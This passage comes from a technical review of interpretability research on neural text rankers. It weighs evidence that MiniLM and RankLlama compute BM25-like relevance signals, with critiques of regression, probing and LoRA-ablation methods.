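where the regression fits *c* and all the *a*<sub>i</sub>, *b*<sub>i</sub> and *g*<sub>i</sub>. A formula with BM25's structure would be the special case in which every *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> is zero and *g*<sub>i</sub> is the same at every position.

Lu and colleagues first limited the queries to five tokens, fitted the regression on 80% of their MS MARCO data and tested it on the rest. Its predictions correlated with the cross-encoder's scores at 0.816, compared with 0.420 for BM25 with tuned constants. The regression thus accounts for about 67% of the variance in the scores, and BM25 for 18%.

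This comparison favours the linear model. BM25 has to count words in the text, whereas the regression starts from attention values that the cross-encoder has already computed. Vast and colleagues found that in two of the 13 heads, 4.9 and 7.9, the strongest match drew much more attention in relevant passages than in random ones. A regression on such values could predict the score well even if the attention reflected something other than a soft word count. Running the same regression on 13 other heads would help rule this out, but the paper's only such control is a set of random features.

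The regression is also far more flexible than BM25, which uses the same two constants for every query. For a five-token query, it needs 135 coefficients besides the constant if each head has its own weight at each position, or 15 if the 13 heads are summed first. The main concern is that these coefficients may produce the effect attributed to rarity. Many web queries begin with "what is", so small coefficients at the first two positions would reduce the weight of common words without any IDF. Overfitting is less of a concern because the test used held-out data.

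The product *R*<sub>i</sub>*M*<sub>i</sub> is the part of the regression that BM25 specifically predicts, but Lu and colleagues don't report how well the regression does without it. Their editing test is better evidence for multiplication. Making a query word rarer helped the document that contained it more than the one that didn't, as it would if the network multiplied rarity by match. But the document without the word still gained something, which wouldn't happen under BM25, and the edit may also have strengthened the match itself.

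### High correlation, weaker ranking

Lu and colleagues then used 12 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark that covers subjects such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. They took BM25's top ten documents for each query, a total of 278,194 query-document pairs, and fitted a separate regression for each query length from 1 to 22 tokens. (The paper gives both 19 and 22 as the number of groups.) They present this as a test of generalisation, but they fitted the regressions on 80% of the data from these same datasets. The results can therefore show that the same features are useful on other subjects, but not that a single formula fitted on MS MARCO also works on them.

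| Ranker | Correlation with cross-encoder's scores (median) | Rank correlation with cross-encoder (median) | NDCG@10 (mean) | NDCG@10 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 1 | 1 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| Linear model | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.451 | 0.431 |
| BM25 | 0.457 | 0.464 | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| Random features | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.356 |

The linear model predicts the cross-encoder's scores much better than BM25 does, yet it ranks the documents worse than both the cross-encoder and BM25. The median for both the cross-encoder and BM25 is exactly the value for a query with one relevant document at rank 3. The linear model's median matches rank 4, and the median for random features matches rank 6.

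Lu and colleagues describe the linear model's result as 88.4% alignment with the cross-encoder's effectiveness, which is roughly the ratio of the two means. By the same measure, random features reach 69%, because with only ten candidates a random order puts some relevant documents near the top. The linear model closes about 63% of the gap between random features and the cross-encoder, and BM25 closes all of it.

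#### How both results can be true

One reason is that the linear model can raise its correlation by predicting score differences between queries, which don't affect the ranking. The rarity term *a*<sub>i</sub>*R*<sub>i</sub> is the same for every document ranked for a query, but it can still improve the correlation if the cross-encoder tends to give higher scores for queries with certain kinds of words. If half of the variance in the scores lay between queries, a formula that predicted only each query's average score would reach a correlation of 0.71, even though it couldn't rank the documents for any query.

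The correlations of 0.840 and 0.457 seem to pool many queries, because they vary little from group to group and have tiny p-values. The rank correlations appear to come from individual queries, since their median p-value is 0.072, which would be impossible for a correlation this strong over thousands of pairs. This makes them more relevant to ranking. The linear model's median of 0.762 is still well above BM25's, so the model captures a good part of the cross-encoder's order. But its mean is only 0.663, with a standard deviation of 0.314, so for some queries the two orders have little in common.

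Even within one query, a linear model can fit the cross-encoder's scores well overall and still misorder the top documents. Suppose the cross-encoder scores five documents 8, 7.5, 7, −4 and −5, and the linear model scores them 7, 7.5, 8, −4 and −5. The correlation is 0.99, but the linear model has reversed the top three. If only the cross-encoder's first choice is relevant, NDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.5.

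Relevance scores may often form two clusters. Qiao, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, found that a BERT cross-encoder gave most passages a probability of relevance near 0 or 1. If MiniLM's scores also form two clusters, a linear model can get a high correlation just by separating the clusters.

BM25's result is less puzzling, because two rankers can order documents quite differently and still be equally good. A query may have several relevant documents, and each ranker makes its own mistakes. But an imitation of the cross-encoder inherits the cross-encoder's mistakes and adds its own.

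#### The choice of candidates

The cross-encoder itself did slightly worse than BM25 here, although the same type of model easily beats BM25 on ordinary web questions. The unfamiliar subjects are probably one cause. Another is that the test let the cross-encoder reorder only BM25's top ten. In Rau and Kamps's experiment, two thirds of the passages in a cross-encoder's top ten came from further down BM25's list, and this test ruled out such improvements.

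The choice also makes BM25 look less similar to the cross-encoder than it is. All ten candidates have high BM25 scores, so the scores vary less within a query, which lowers the correlation.

The cross-encoder had no advantage over BM25 on these candidates, so the test provides little evidence on whether the circuit accounts for most of the model's ranking. A better test would rerank a hundred candidates on MS MARCO, where the cross-encoder clearly beats BM25, and measure how much of that advantage the linear model keeps.

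### What the linear model leaves out

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and that their approximation is incomplete. They suggest the missing part could come from non-linear computation, attention heads that other data would reveal, the MLP layers, which they didn't analyse, or world knowledge the model acquired before it learned to rank. Their wording also became more cautious. The first version of the paper describes a semantic variant of BM25 as "precisely implemented" in the network, while the published abstract calls the computation "similar to" BM25.

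There is some reason to examine the components that Lu and colleagues skipped. In MiniLM, Vast and colleagues used a gradient method that picked out individual MLP neurons as well as attention heads among the most important components. They also found that when a passage is relevant, head 9.2 concentrates its attention on particular document words, but doesn't favour words that also appear in the query. They think the head may detect matches in meaning. The linear model doesn't include head 9.2 because it isn't one of the 13 matching heads.

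Another of their experiments suggests that MiniLM may treat a passage as relevant unless it detects signs that it isn't. They took a query and an unrelated passage, blocked all attention except that from CLS to itself, and gradually raised this remaining weight from 0 to 1. The predicted probability of relevance rose with it (correlation 0.92). BM25, by contrast, starts at zero and adds points for matches.

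That difference may not matter for ranking, because subtracting points for each missing match gives the same order as adding points for each match. Using evidence that a passage is about something else would be a real departure from BM25. However, the experiment used a single query-passage pair and a very unnatural intervention. In a related test, MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking quality even when CLS could attend only to itself, which Vast and colleagues attribute to an information leak in their set-up.

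### BM25 or another formula

Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may implement a different term-matching formula, such as TF-IDF or query likelihood. Their linear model can't distinguish these from BM25. Rosset, Diaz and colleagues (2019) note that BM25 and query likelihood both score a document separately for each query term and add up the results. TF-IDF does the same, so finding a sum over query terms doesn't favour any of the three.

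Query likelihood ranks documents by how probable the query would be if someone drew its words at random from the document. To keep a missing word from reducing the probability to zero, the formula mixes in the word's frequency in the whole collection. In a common version, documents of equal length are ranked by

$$\sum_{t\in q}\ln\left(1+\frac{\text{TF}(t,d)}{\mu\,p_t}\right)$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of all words in the collection that are *t*, and μ is a constant. Rare words have a small *p*<sub>t</sub>, so they count for more even though the formula contains no explicit IDF.

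The three formulas can disagree about the same documents. In the earlier example of a million documents, 1,000 contain "Quebec" and 100,000 contain "city". Suppose the documents average 100 words, each word occurs once in every document that contains it, and μ is 1,000. Three new documents of average length then get these scores for the query "Quebec city":

| Occurrences in the document | TF-IDF | BM25 | Query likelihood |
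|---|---|---|---|
| Three "Quebec", no "city" | **20.72** | 10.85 | 5.71 |
| Two "Quebec", one "city" | 16.01 | **11.69** | 6.00 |
| One "Quebec", four "city" | 15.69 | 10.62 | **6.22** |

Each formula ranks a different document first. TF-IDF ranks the document that repeats "Quebec" first, because the third occurrence adds as much to the score as the first. BM25 ranks a document containing both words first, because further repetitions of "city" soon add little. In query likelihood, the contribution of "Quebec" levels off much faster than that of "city", so the document that repeats "city" ranks first.

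A few such comparisons wouldn't be enough, because the results depend on the constants. With a very large *k*₁ and *b* = 0, BM25 is practically the same as TF-IDF. A more reliable test would look for patterns that hold whatever the constants are. In BM25, at a fixed document length, the second occurrence of a word adds the same fraction of what the first added, however rare the word is. With *k*₁ = 1.2, that fraction is 37.5%. In TF-IDF it is always 100%, and in query likelihood it depends on the word's rarity (15% for "Quebec" and 58% for "city" in the example).

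Lu and colleagues could test this on the five sentences whose pronouns they replaced with a query term. They would need to measure the score after each replacement, not just attention, and compare rare terms with common ones. The result isn't obvious. Attention to a repeated word levels off sooner when the head matches that word more strongly. If MiniLM's heads match rare words more strongly, as ColBERT does, rare words would saturate faster, as they do in query likelihood.

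Researchers could also test the effect of length by appending neutral text to well-matching and poorly matching passages and comparing how much their scores fall. In BM25, extra text reduces the value of a document's matches, so a document with no matches loses nothing. In query likelihood, it lowers every document's score by the same amount, whether or not the document matches the query. Soft matches would make this difference harder to detect, since few passages contain no word related to the query.

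### Why BERT breaks the axioms

Câmara and Hauff found almost no adherence to the axioms behind BM25, which is surprising if a BERT-type ranker computes something like BM25. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, takes their result to mean that the axioms alone cannot explain why BERT ranks so well. Lu and colleagues reply that the problem is how researchers have applied the axioms. They argue that earlier work tested axioms one at a time, whereas the model combines several heuristics, so researchers should analyse axioms in combination.

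The reply is partly right, since real documents differ in many ways at once. But combining heuristics isn't enough to explain DistilBERT's violations of TFC1. Query likelihood also combines term frequency, rarity and length, and it satisfied TFC1 in 99% of cases in the same test, compared with 61% for DistilBERT.

Soft matching, the semantic part of a semantic BM25, might explain them. Partial credit for many related words could outweigh one extra exact match, especially in long documents. But then soft matches would often determine the order, and we would learn less about how the model ranks from its resemblance to BM25. The two studies also used different models, and Câmara and Hauff tested whole web documents instead of short passages.

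Researchers could test this reply. If MiniLM breaks the axioms because it combines soft matches with rarity, the linear model should break them on the same pairs of documents. Where only MiniLM breaks them, the cause must be something outside the proposed formula.

### Do document vectors depend on the query?

Lu and colleagues also use their circuit to settle an older disagreement about whether the vectors of document words in BERT cross-encoders depend on the query. They cite Qiao and colleagues for the view that the vectors do, and Zhan and colleagues for the view that they mostly don't.

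Qiao and colleagues removed one word at a time from passages for 100 MS MARCO queries. Most removals hardly changed BERT's score, but a few lowered it from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The influential words were often query words or close paraphrases, such as "macchiato" and "coffee" for the query "What is a macchiato coffee drink". An older neural ranker relied more on loosely related words, in this case "visible mark". Removing all the very common words, such as "the", had no effect on BERT's ranking quality, even though BERT gave them as much attention as other words. These results fit a count of matches weighted by rarity.

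When BERT encoded the query and passage separately, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage) was only 0.043, compared with 0.337 for the cross-encoder and 0.176 for BM25. Later bi-encoders such as TAS-B rank well, so the low score is probably due to the training method.

In *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020) used probes, attribution and blocked attention to study a smaller BERT cross-encoder. They concluded that BERT collects information about the document at the query tokens, while the vectors of the document tokens stay independent of the query. They suggested that this independence might make it possible to turn BERT into a more efficient model that represents documents separately from queries.

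Lu and colleagues reconcile the two views by dividing the process into stages. In layers 0 to 8, the matching heads find exact and similar words, which gives the document's vectors a query-specific signal. Lu and colleagues interpret Qiao and colleagues as suggesting the same thing. In layers 8 and 9, the signal moves to the query tokens, where Zhan and colleagues found it.

The order of events is plausible, but the details don't quite match the circuit. A matching head that attends from a query word to the document writes its result directly at the query word. Heads 8.10 and 9.11, which are supposed to move the signal out of the document, mainly pass it between query words. The circuit therefore fits Zhan and colleagues' account even in the early layers.

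A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Qiao and colleagues removed document words to see which ones affect the score, while Zhan and colleagues asked where the network stores the evidence. A cross-encoder's score could depend heavily on "macchiato" in a passage even if the query doesn't affect that word's vector, as long as the query's "macchiato" attends to it.

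Vast and colleagues' results don't support a strict version of either account. In all three of their cross-encoders, attention between query and document is already important in the early layers, while the model is still building up context within each text. Zhan and colleagues had described these as separate steps. The matching heads also work in both directions. Heads whose query-to-document attention rises more when the passage is relevant also tend to show a larger rise in document-to-query attention. So document vectors receive information from the query, although in MiniLM most of the evidence reaches CLS through the query tokens.

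## Classical features in large language models fine-tuned to rank

The BM25-like circuit was found in MiniLM, which is much smaller than the rerankers built on large language models. In *Probing Ranking LLMs*, Chowdhury and Allan (2024) looked for classical signals in RankLlama, one of these larger rerankers, and could not find BM25. A 2025 version, with Atharva Nijasure as a third author, extends the search to four models.

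RankLlama is the open language model Llama 2, fine-tuned on MS MARCO to score one passage at a time. Its input is the query, the passage and an end token, in that order. A linear layer computes the score from the end token's final vector. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, while the 13-billion version has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. The researchers themselves fine-tuned the other two models, RankLlama3-8b and RankPythia-6.9b, using the same data and loss for both.

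### Probing for 26 quantities

Before neural rankers, engineers often trained models on dozens of hand-made statistics about each query-document pair. Chowdhury and Allan took 19 of these from MSLR, a standard dataset of such statistics. For the query "Quebec city" and a 50-word passage that contains "Quebec" twice but not "city", the number of covered query terms is 1 and the covered share is 0.5. The two TF values are 2 and 0, so their sum is 2, their minimum 0 and their mean 1. Dividing the mean by the passage length gives a mean length-normalised TF of 0.02. The list also includes similar statistics for TF·IDF, as well as length, IDF and BM25. Seven further scores measure the similarity of query and document, for example the cosine between their BERT embeddings.

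Chowdhury and Allan used BM25 to fetch 1,000 passages for each of 500 MS MARCO queries. For each feature, they assembled more than 10,000 query-passage pairs that covered the feature's range evenly. They recorded the residual stream after every layer and averaged it over all the tokens, which left one vector per layer for each pair. (They call its entries MLP neurons, but the residual stream also contains whatever the attention heads have written to it.)

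A linear probe then predicted each feature from the averaged entries. Its R² on held-out pairs compares the predictions *ŷ* with the true values *y* and their average *ȳ*:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2}$$

The probe was sparse, meaning that it should rely on only a few entries. To get this, the fitting procedure, called Lasso, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. (The paper also calls the probe a ridge regression, which shrinks weights without removing them.)

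Chowdhury and Allan counted a feature as strongly present if its R² exceeded 0.85 in any layer, and as absent if it was below 0.1 in the final layer.

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Number and share of query terms covered | 0.95 to 0.98 in all four models |
| Mean length-normalised TF | Above 0.85 |
| Variance of TF·IDF | Above 0.85 |
| Minimum of TF and of TF·IDF | 1.0 in all four models |
| Sum and maximum of TF, of length-normalised TF and of TF·IDF | Below 0.1 in the final layer |
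| Length | Below 0.1 in the final layer |
| BM25 | No discernible representation (2024 version) |

Coverage, mean length-normalised TF and the variance of TF·IDF were easier to decode from later layers than from earlier ones. The two similarity scores based on the older neural models BERT and T5 reached an R² of about 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.82 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The cosine between TF·IDF vectors had the lowest R² of the similarity scores.

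The researchers conclude that the features a probe can read are important to the models and that the others are not. Probing can't establish either claim. It can show that a model encodes a feature, but not that the model uses it. If the probe can't read a feature, the feature may be missing, or the procedure may have hidden it, which could have happened here in several ways.

### Why a feature can be present but unreadable

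#### Averaging over tokens

Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 1 at every passage token that matches a query term and 0 everywhere else. Its average over the passage tokens is 0.04 for a 50-token passage with two matches and also for a 100-token passage with four. The average preserves the share of tokens that match but loses the number of matches and the length of the passage.

The results fit this pattern fairly well. Mean length-normalised TF, which is proportional to that share for a given query, was readable, while the sum of TF and the length were not. The division by length could therefore come from the researchers' averaging rather than from the model. They also tried taking each entry's maximum over the tokens, with similar results, but a maximum doesn't reflect the number of matches either, since it is 1 whether there is one match or four.

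RankLlama computes its score from the last token's representation, without averaging over tokens. In an average over 100 tokens, a count stored only in the last token would have a weight of one hundredth. Probing the last token alone would directly test what information is available to the scoring layer.

Averaging doesn't always remove information about passage length. An entry that rises steadily with position has a higher average in a longer passage. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probes could predict the length of MS MARCO passages.

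#### A failed fit is not a negative correlation

Some of the R² values were strongly negative, which Chowdhury and Allan mistakenly interpret as negative correlations between the feature and the neurons. If an entry always equals 10 minus the feature, their correlation is −1, but the probe can predict the feature perfectly by giving the entry a weight of −1, so R² is 1. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, according to the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score* function, so a negative value means that the probe did worse than that.

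Overfitting is a common cause of negative R² values. With 60% of the 10,000 pairs used for training, a probe fits up to 4,096 weights to 6,000 examples. If the data are roughly normally distributed and there is no penalty on the weights, the squared error on new pairs is about 3.2 times the variance that the activations can't explain. A feature for which the activations explain half the variance would then get an R² of about −0.6. The penalty should prevent most of this, but the strongly negative values suggest that the fit failed for some reason, so they are very weak evidence about the model.

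#### Mean but not sum

It is hard to reconcile the finding that the mean of length-normalised TF was readable with the finding that its sum was not. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of query terms, and that number should also be readable, since it equals the number of covered terms divided by the covered share, both of which were readable.

A linear probe can predict the product of two factors well even though it can't multiply them. If the factors vary independently, with standard deviations of 40% and 80% of their averages, and the probe can read both perfectly, the best linear prediction of their product has an R² of 0.89. Chowdhury and Allan report values near zero in all four models. A problem with the labels, the selection of pairs or the fitting seems a more likely explanation than all four models encoding the mean but losing the sum.

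#### Rarity within the retrieved passages

The researchers computed IDF from only the passages retrieved for each query (1,000 of them in the 2024 version) instead of the whole collection. This can give a rarer query word a lower IDF than a more common one, because the rarer a word is, the more BM25 favours passages that contain it, which makes it more common among the results. In the earlier example of a million documents, "Quebec" had an IDF of 6.91 and "city" 2.20. If BM25 retrieves 1,000 passages for "Quebec city", and 900 of them contain "Quebec" and 400 contain "city", the same formula gives "Quebec" an IDF of −2.19 and "city" 0.40.

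If the BM25 labels used the same IDF values, the probes were trained to predict a quantity that no good ranker would compute. This alone could explain why they failed to predict it. It also makes the positive result for the variance of TF·IDF harder to interpret.

### How much the readable features show

The perfect scores for the minimum features may be an artefact. The minimum TF is zero whenever a passage lacks even one query term, which is normal for longer queries. If every pair in a test set has the value zero, a probe that always predicts zero makes no errors. R² is then undefined, but scikit-learn returns 1.0 by default. The researchers tried to balance their datasets, which should have prevented this, but scores of exactly 1.0 in four different models suggest that the test values were constant.

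The coverage results are more impressive. A passage covers a query term only if the two texts share a word, and a linear probe can't compare words, so some part of the network must have compared them. But the R² of 0.95 to 0.98 could overstate how much of this the network does, because the paper doesn't mention keeping the training queries out of the test set. With 500 queries and thousands of weights, a probe could learn each query's average coverage, which is higher for longer queries. If 80% of the variance in coverage lay between queries, a probe that learned these averages would reach an R² of 0.8 without using the passage.

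Chowdhury and Allan found that probes could also recover the sum of the covered share, mean length-normalised TF and the variance of TF·IDF, as well as the square and cube of that sum. They suggest that the model may have learned some power of this sum. But when probes can recover individual features, they can usually recover their sum too, and these three features are on very different scales. For example, if a three-word query has TF values of 0, 1 and 2 in a 60-word passage, and every word has an IDF of 5, the covered share is 0.67, mean length-normalised TF is 0.017, and the variance of TF·IDF is 16.7. Unless the researchers rescaled the features first, they were mostly probing for the variance again.

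#### Scientific papers and programming questions

To test whether the features depend on the training data, the researchers repeated the probing on SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, and on duplicate questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The results hardly changed in three of the models. In the 13-billion RankLlama, length, the sum and mean of TF, and the mean of TF·IDF were readable on MS MARCO but not on the new data. Chowdhury and Allan think this model overfitted to MS MARCO.

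That explanation is possible, but the probes may have overfitted instead, since they have 5,120 weights to fit on this model rather than 4,096. Probing the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 before fine-tuning would help. If length were also readable from its activations on MS MARCO passages, training on ranking couldn't be the cause.

#### The attribution check

Because probing is correlational, the researchers also tested whether the neurons they had found affect the ranking. They used Shapley values, which measure the average change in NDCG when a neuron is added to different combinations of others. They considered final-layer neurons with an R² above 0.85 and ran the test on 100 query-document pairs per model. The groups of neurons "ranked within the 95th percentile" in 79 cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 84 for the 13-billion-parameter one. This presumably means the top 5%, in which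 case about five per model would be expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the features do. A neuron can encode coverage along with several other things, and its Shapley value measures their combined effect. The sparse probe may also tend to select influential neurons whatever feature it is trained to predict. Lasso penalises large weights, so it favours neurons whose activations vary a lot, because they need only small weights. These neurons are also likely to have a large effect on the score. Repeating the check with neurons selected for an irrelevant feature, such as the number of commas in the passage, would show how much of the effect is specific to ranking features.

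### The missing control

These results don't show what the models learned from ranking data, because Chowdhury and Allan did not probe any of the base models. Tracking repeated words helps a language model predict text even without ranking training, since a word that has occurred once is more likely to occur again, so the coverage signal could have been present before fine-tuning.

Wallat, Beringer and colleagues (2023) did include this control for BERT in *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*. They used a probe on each layer of three models to predict which of ten bins a query-passage pair's BM25 score fell into. The models were the original BERT, a cross-encoder fine-tuned on MS MARCO passages and another fine-tuned on documents. The probe was a small non-linear network that learned which tokens to draw on instead of simply averaging them.

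All three models did far better than random embeddings, and the original BERT was only slightly less accurate than the rankers, so BERT encodes most of this information before it learns to rank. Wallat and colleagues also computed how many bits it takes to transmit the correct bins when the receiver trains a probe on the examples that have already arrived. The message is short if a probe can learn the task from few examples. It was markedly shorter for the passage ranker than for the other two models, so learning to rank passages seems to have made the BM25 information more accessible.

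BM25 was easiest to read in layers 5 and 6. It then became gradually harder to read, and much harder in layer 12, the last. This matters for RankLlama because Chowdhury and Allan test for absence only in the final layer. Their test could count a signal as absent even if a ranker uses it halfway through and then merges it into its score.

Wallat and colleagues also trained rankers to predict BM25 as a second task. On the 2019 TREC test, NDCG@10 rose from 0.678 to 0.690 when they attached this task to layer 6, and fell to 0.659 when they attached it to layer 12. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that a ranker's last layer should encode BM25.

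A readable signal may still be unused, and a later study tests this for a bi-encoder called TCT-ColBERT. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, averaged the token vectors of the query and of the passage, then averaged the two results. They found the direction *u* along which these vectors vary most closely with BM25 and removed it from every vector *h*:

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

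They report that removing BM25 information harmed retrieval, more so in layers 8 to 11 than in the last layer. Removing information about semantic similarity had no substantial effect. The removed direction may have carried more than BM25, because passages with high BM25 scores are also more often on the right topic.

This experiment also limits how much we can blame on averaging, because its vectors were averaged too and still contained BM25 information that could be removed. However, Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand only required a probe to beat chance, a lower standard than the R² of 0.85 that Chowdhury and Allan wanted.

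### Does RankLlama contradict MiniLM?

Lu and colleagues traced how matches reach MiniLM's score, while Chowdhury and Allan checked whether the exact BM25 value can be read from RankLlama's averaged activations. Because these tests differ, their results don't show that only MiniLM computes something like BM25. Nobody has published the same test on both models.

MiniLM might well fail the RankLlama test. Its scores correlate with those of a tuned BM25 at 0.42, so a probe that read MiniLM's own score perfectly would predict BM25 with an R² of only 0.18, though other directions in the network might allow a better prediction. A ranker that gives partial credit for related words computes a different number from one that counts exact matches, even if the two formulas have the same structure. We should therefore expect a probe for exact BM25 to have an R² below 0.85 on a ranker that computes a semantic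 BM25.

The features that were readable in RankLlama are also closer to BM25 than they look. If we set *k*₁ to zero in the BM25 formula, TF cancels out and each query term in the document contributes its IDF. If all the IDF values are also 1, the formula just counts the covered query terms. This count, the clearest finding in RankLlama, is thus an extreme case of BM25 in which TF saturates immediately and rarity has no weight. The finding fits a BM25-like ranker at least as well as any other kind, though it doesn't show that RankLlama computes the full formula.

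The models themselves may also differ. Vast and colleagues found that even three BERT-type cross-encoders differ in how they build up the relevance signal at CLS and in the form it takes there. RankLlama is much larger, and like Gaggle it processes text from left to right, so it can't gather matches at the query's positions as MiniLM does. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) reports that LLM rerankers' rankings diverge from BM25's, but so do MiniLM's, so this doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

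On current evidence, the conflict comes mostly from differences in method, and whether RankLlama contains a BM25-like circuit is an open question. The easiest way to make progress would be to run Chowdhury and Allan's probes on MiniLM. If the probes could not find BM25 there either, their failure to find it in RankLlama would no longer be evidence against such a circuit. Path patching on RankLlama would be more informative but would take far more computation.

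### What LoRA fine-tuning changes

Comparing a model before and after it learns to rank avoids part of this problem, because whatever the base model already encoded is the same on both sides. All four of the probed models learned ranking through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes the comparison unusually convenient. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it is and learns a small correction:

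$$W'=W+\frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The number *r* is the rank, and *a* is a constant that scales the correction. With a rank of 32, the correction has 262,144 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in *W*. With a rank of 1, it has 8,192 and can only add one output direction, in proportion to how far the input extends in one input direction. A researcher can also remove the correction from any part of the network to restore the original weights.

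Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025), in *How Relevance Emerges*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on MS MARCO and tested them on the 2019 TREC queries. The models learned quickly, with Llama's NDCG@10 rising from 0.19 after ten training steps to 0.72 after 100 and 0.76 after 300.

A rank of 1 was enough, scoring 0.751 for Llama, 0.728 for Mistral and 0.745 for Pythia, compared with 0.738, 0.685 and 0.746 at rank 32. Mistral scored lowest at rank 2, with 0.579, which suggests that results vary widely between training runs and that the exact order of the ranks means little. The rank-1 result makes it more likely that fine-tuning redirects what the base model can already do rather than building complex new mechanisms. But a rank of 1 applies to each adapted matrix separately, which still allows well over a hundred small corrections across 32 layers.

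#### Attention against MLP updates

Nijasure and colleagues then took models fine-tuned at rank 8 and removed the corrections from either the attention heads or the MLP layers. NDCG on the 2019 queries was:

| Corrections kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
| MLP only | 0.434 | 0.439 | 0.626 |
| Attention only | 0.599 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
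| Both | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.757 |

The attention corrections alone preserve 68% to 90% of the improvement, and the MLP corrections alone preserve 43% to 77%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the effects of the two sets of corrections partly overlap.

Llama can learn to rank almost as well without attention corrections. When Nijasure and colleagues trained only the MLP corrections from the start, it reached 0.750, about 98% of the result with both. Removing the attention corrections after joint training lowers the score substantially because the MLP corrections had adapted to them. The table therefore shows how much the model from one training run relied on each component, but it doesn't establish which components a ranker needs.

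In the models with only MLP corrections, layers 5 to 15 mattered most. With corrections in just these 11 layers, Llama scored 0.668 and kept about 85% of the improvement. Mistral and Pythia kept less of it, scoring 0.556 and 0.590.

### Where attention shifts

In August 2026, the same group reported a more detailed version of this experiment on RankLlama in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026). They examined the attention corrections in the 7-billion-parameter model by single head, single layer and window of six neighbouring layers. In "omit" runs they removed the attention corrections from one of these parts, and in "keep" runs they removed them from everywhere else. They left the MLP corrections in place throughout.

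Each of 50 MS MARCO queries came with one relevant passage and 99 random ones. The fine-tuned model had an NDCG of 0.911. The base model with a scoring layer attached had 0.199, no better than a random order, which would score about 0.21. The test is fairly easy for a trained model because a random passage is usually about a different topic from the query, so it measures whether a ranker can find the right topic more than whether it can choose among good candidates.

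Layers 10 to 18 stood out in both kinds of run, and layer 29 also stood out in single-layer tests. Omitting the corrections in layers 13 to 18 lowered NDCG more than omitting those in any other window. Keeping only the corrections in a window within layers 10 to 18 raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the base model, over half of the full improvement of 0.712.

This last figure combines the effect of the attention corrections in those layers with the effect of all the MLP corrections, because the keep runs include the MLP corrections and the base model they are compared with has none. In the three models of the 2025 study, MLP corrections alone accounted for 43% to 77% of the improvement. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a RankLlama that has the MLP corrections but no attention corrections, and that comparison is missing. Keeping the attention correction in any single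 layer other than 14 or 29 gave nearly the same improvement, as one would expect if most of it came from the MLP corrections that all these runs share. The omit runs don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the middle layers matter.

#### Matching, rarity and interaction

Perlman and colleagues next measured whether fine-tuning changes what the heads attend to. They defined three kinds of token pair. In a lexical match, a token attends to the same word. In a rarity pair, it attends to a rare word. In document-query interaction, a passage token attends to a query token. For each head and each kind of pair *f*, they computed the share of attention that goes to such pairs:

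$$N_f=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in f,\;j>0}\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_{j>0}\alpha_{ij}}$$

The condition *j* > 0 excludes the first token, which receives a lot of attention whatever the text is about. They averaged the shares over 1,000 relevant query-passage pairs and subtracted the base model's values from the fine-tuned model's.

Attention from the passage to the query rose in layers 8 to 22, the clearest of the three trends. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20. Attention to lexical matches mostly fell, especially after layer 11.

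Perlman and colleagues correlated these shifts with the effect on ranking across all windows of six layers. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values.

| Attention that shifted | Correlation with gain when kept | Correlation with change when omitted |
|---|---|---|
| To the same word | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| To rare words | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| From passage to query | 0.71 | −0.68 |
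| From passage to the same word in the query | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| From rare passage words to the same rare word in the query | 0.88 | −0.94 |

So the shifts coincide with the layers where the corrections matter most, but the correlations overstate the strength of the evidence. There are 27 windows, but neighbouring ones share five of their six layers, and only five fit into 32 layers without overlapping. Any quantity that rises in the middle of the network and falls towards both ends would correlate highly with the effect on ranking. With windows of three layers, the correlation for rare words was lower but still 0.79 when kept and −0.80 when omitted.

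The fall in lexical matching may not count against a BM25-like account, because the measure counts a token that attends to itself as a match. A head that stopped attending to its own position and started comparing the passage with the query would show a fall. The fourth and fifth rows exclude self-attention, and they agree much better with the effect on ranking. However, Perlman and colleagues chose to report combinations that had strong correlations. Attention to matching query words may also have risen only because attention to the whole query did, and a figure for query words that don't match would help to rule this out.

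The experiment also defines "rare" broadly. The threshold is roughly the IDF of the 180th most frequent word, so it separates "Quebec" from "the" but not from most ordinary nouns. A shift towards words above this threshold shows that the model attends less to function words. The experiment doesn't test for the much finer distinctions that IDF makes.

A second checkpoint, fine-tuned to rank whole documents, gave similar results. The important layers were roughly 7 to 16, and keeping the attention corrections in only those layers, again with all the MLP corrections, recovered over 70% of the improvement. Attention from document to query again rose in the same region, but the individual features differed between the two models.

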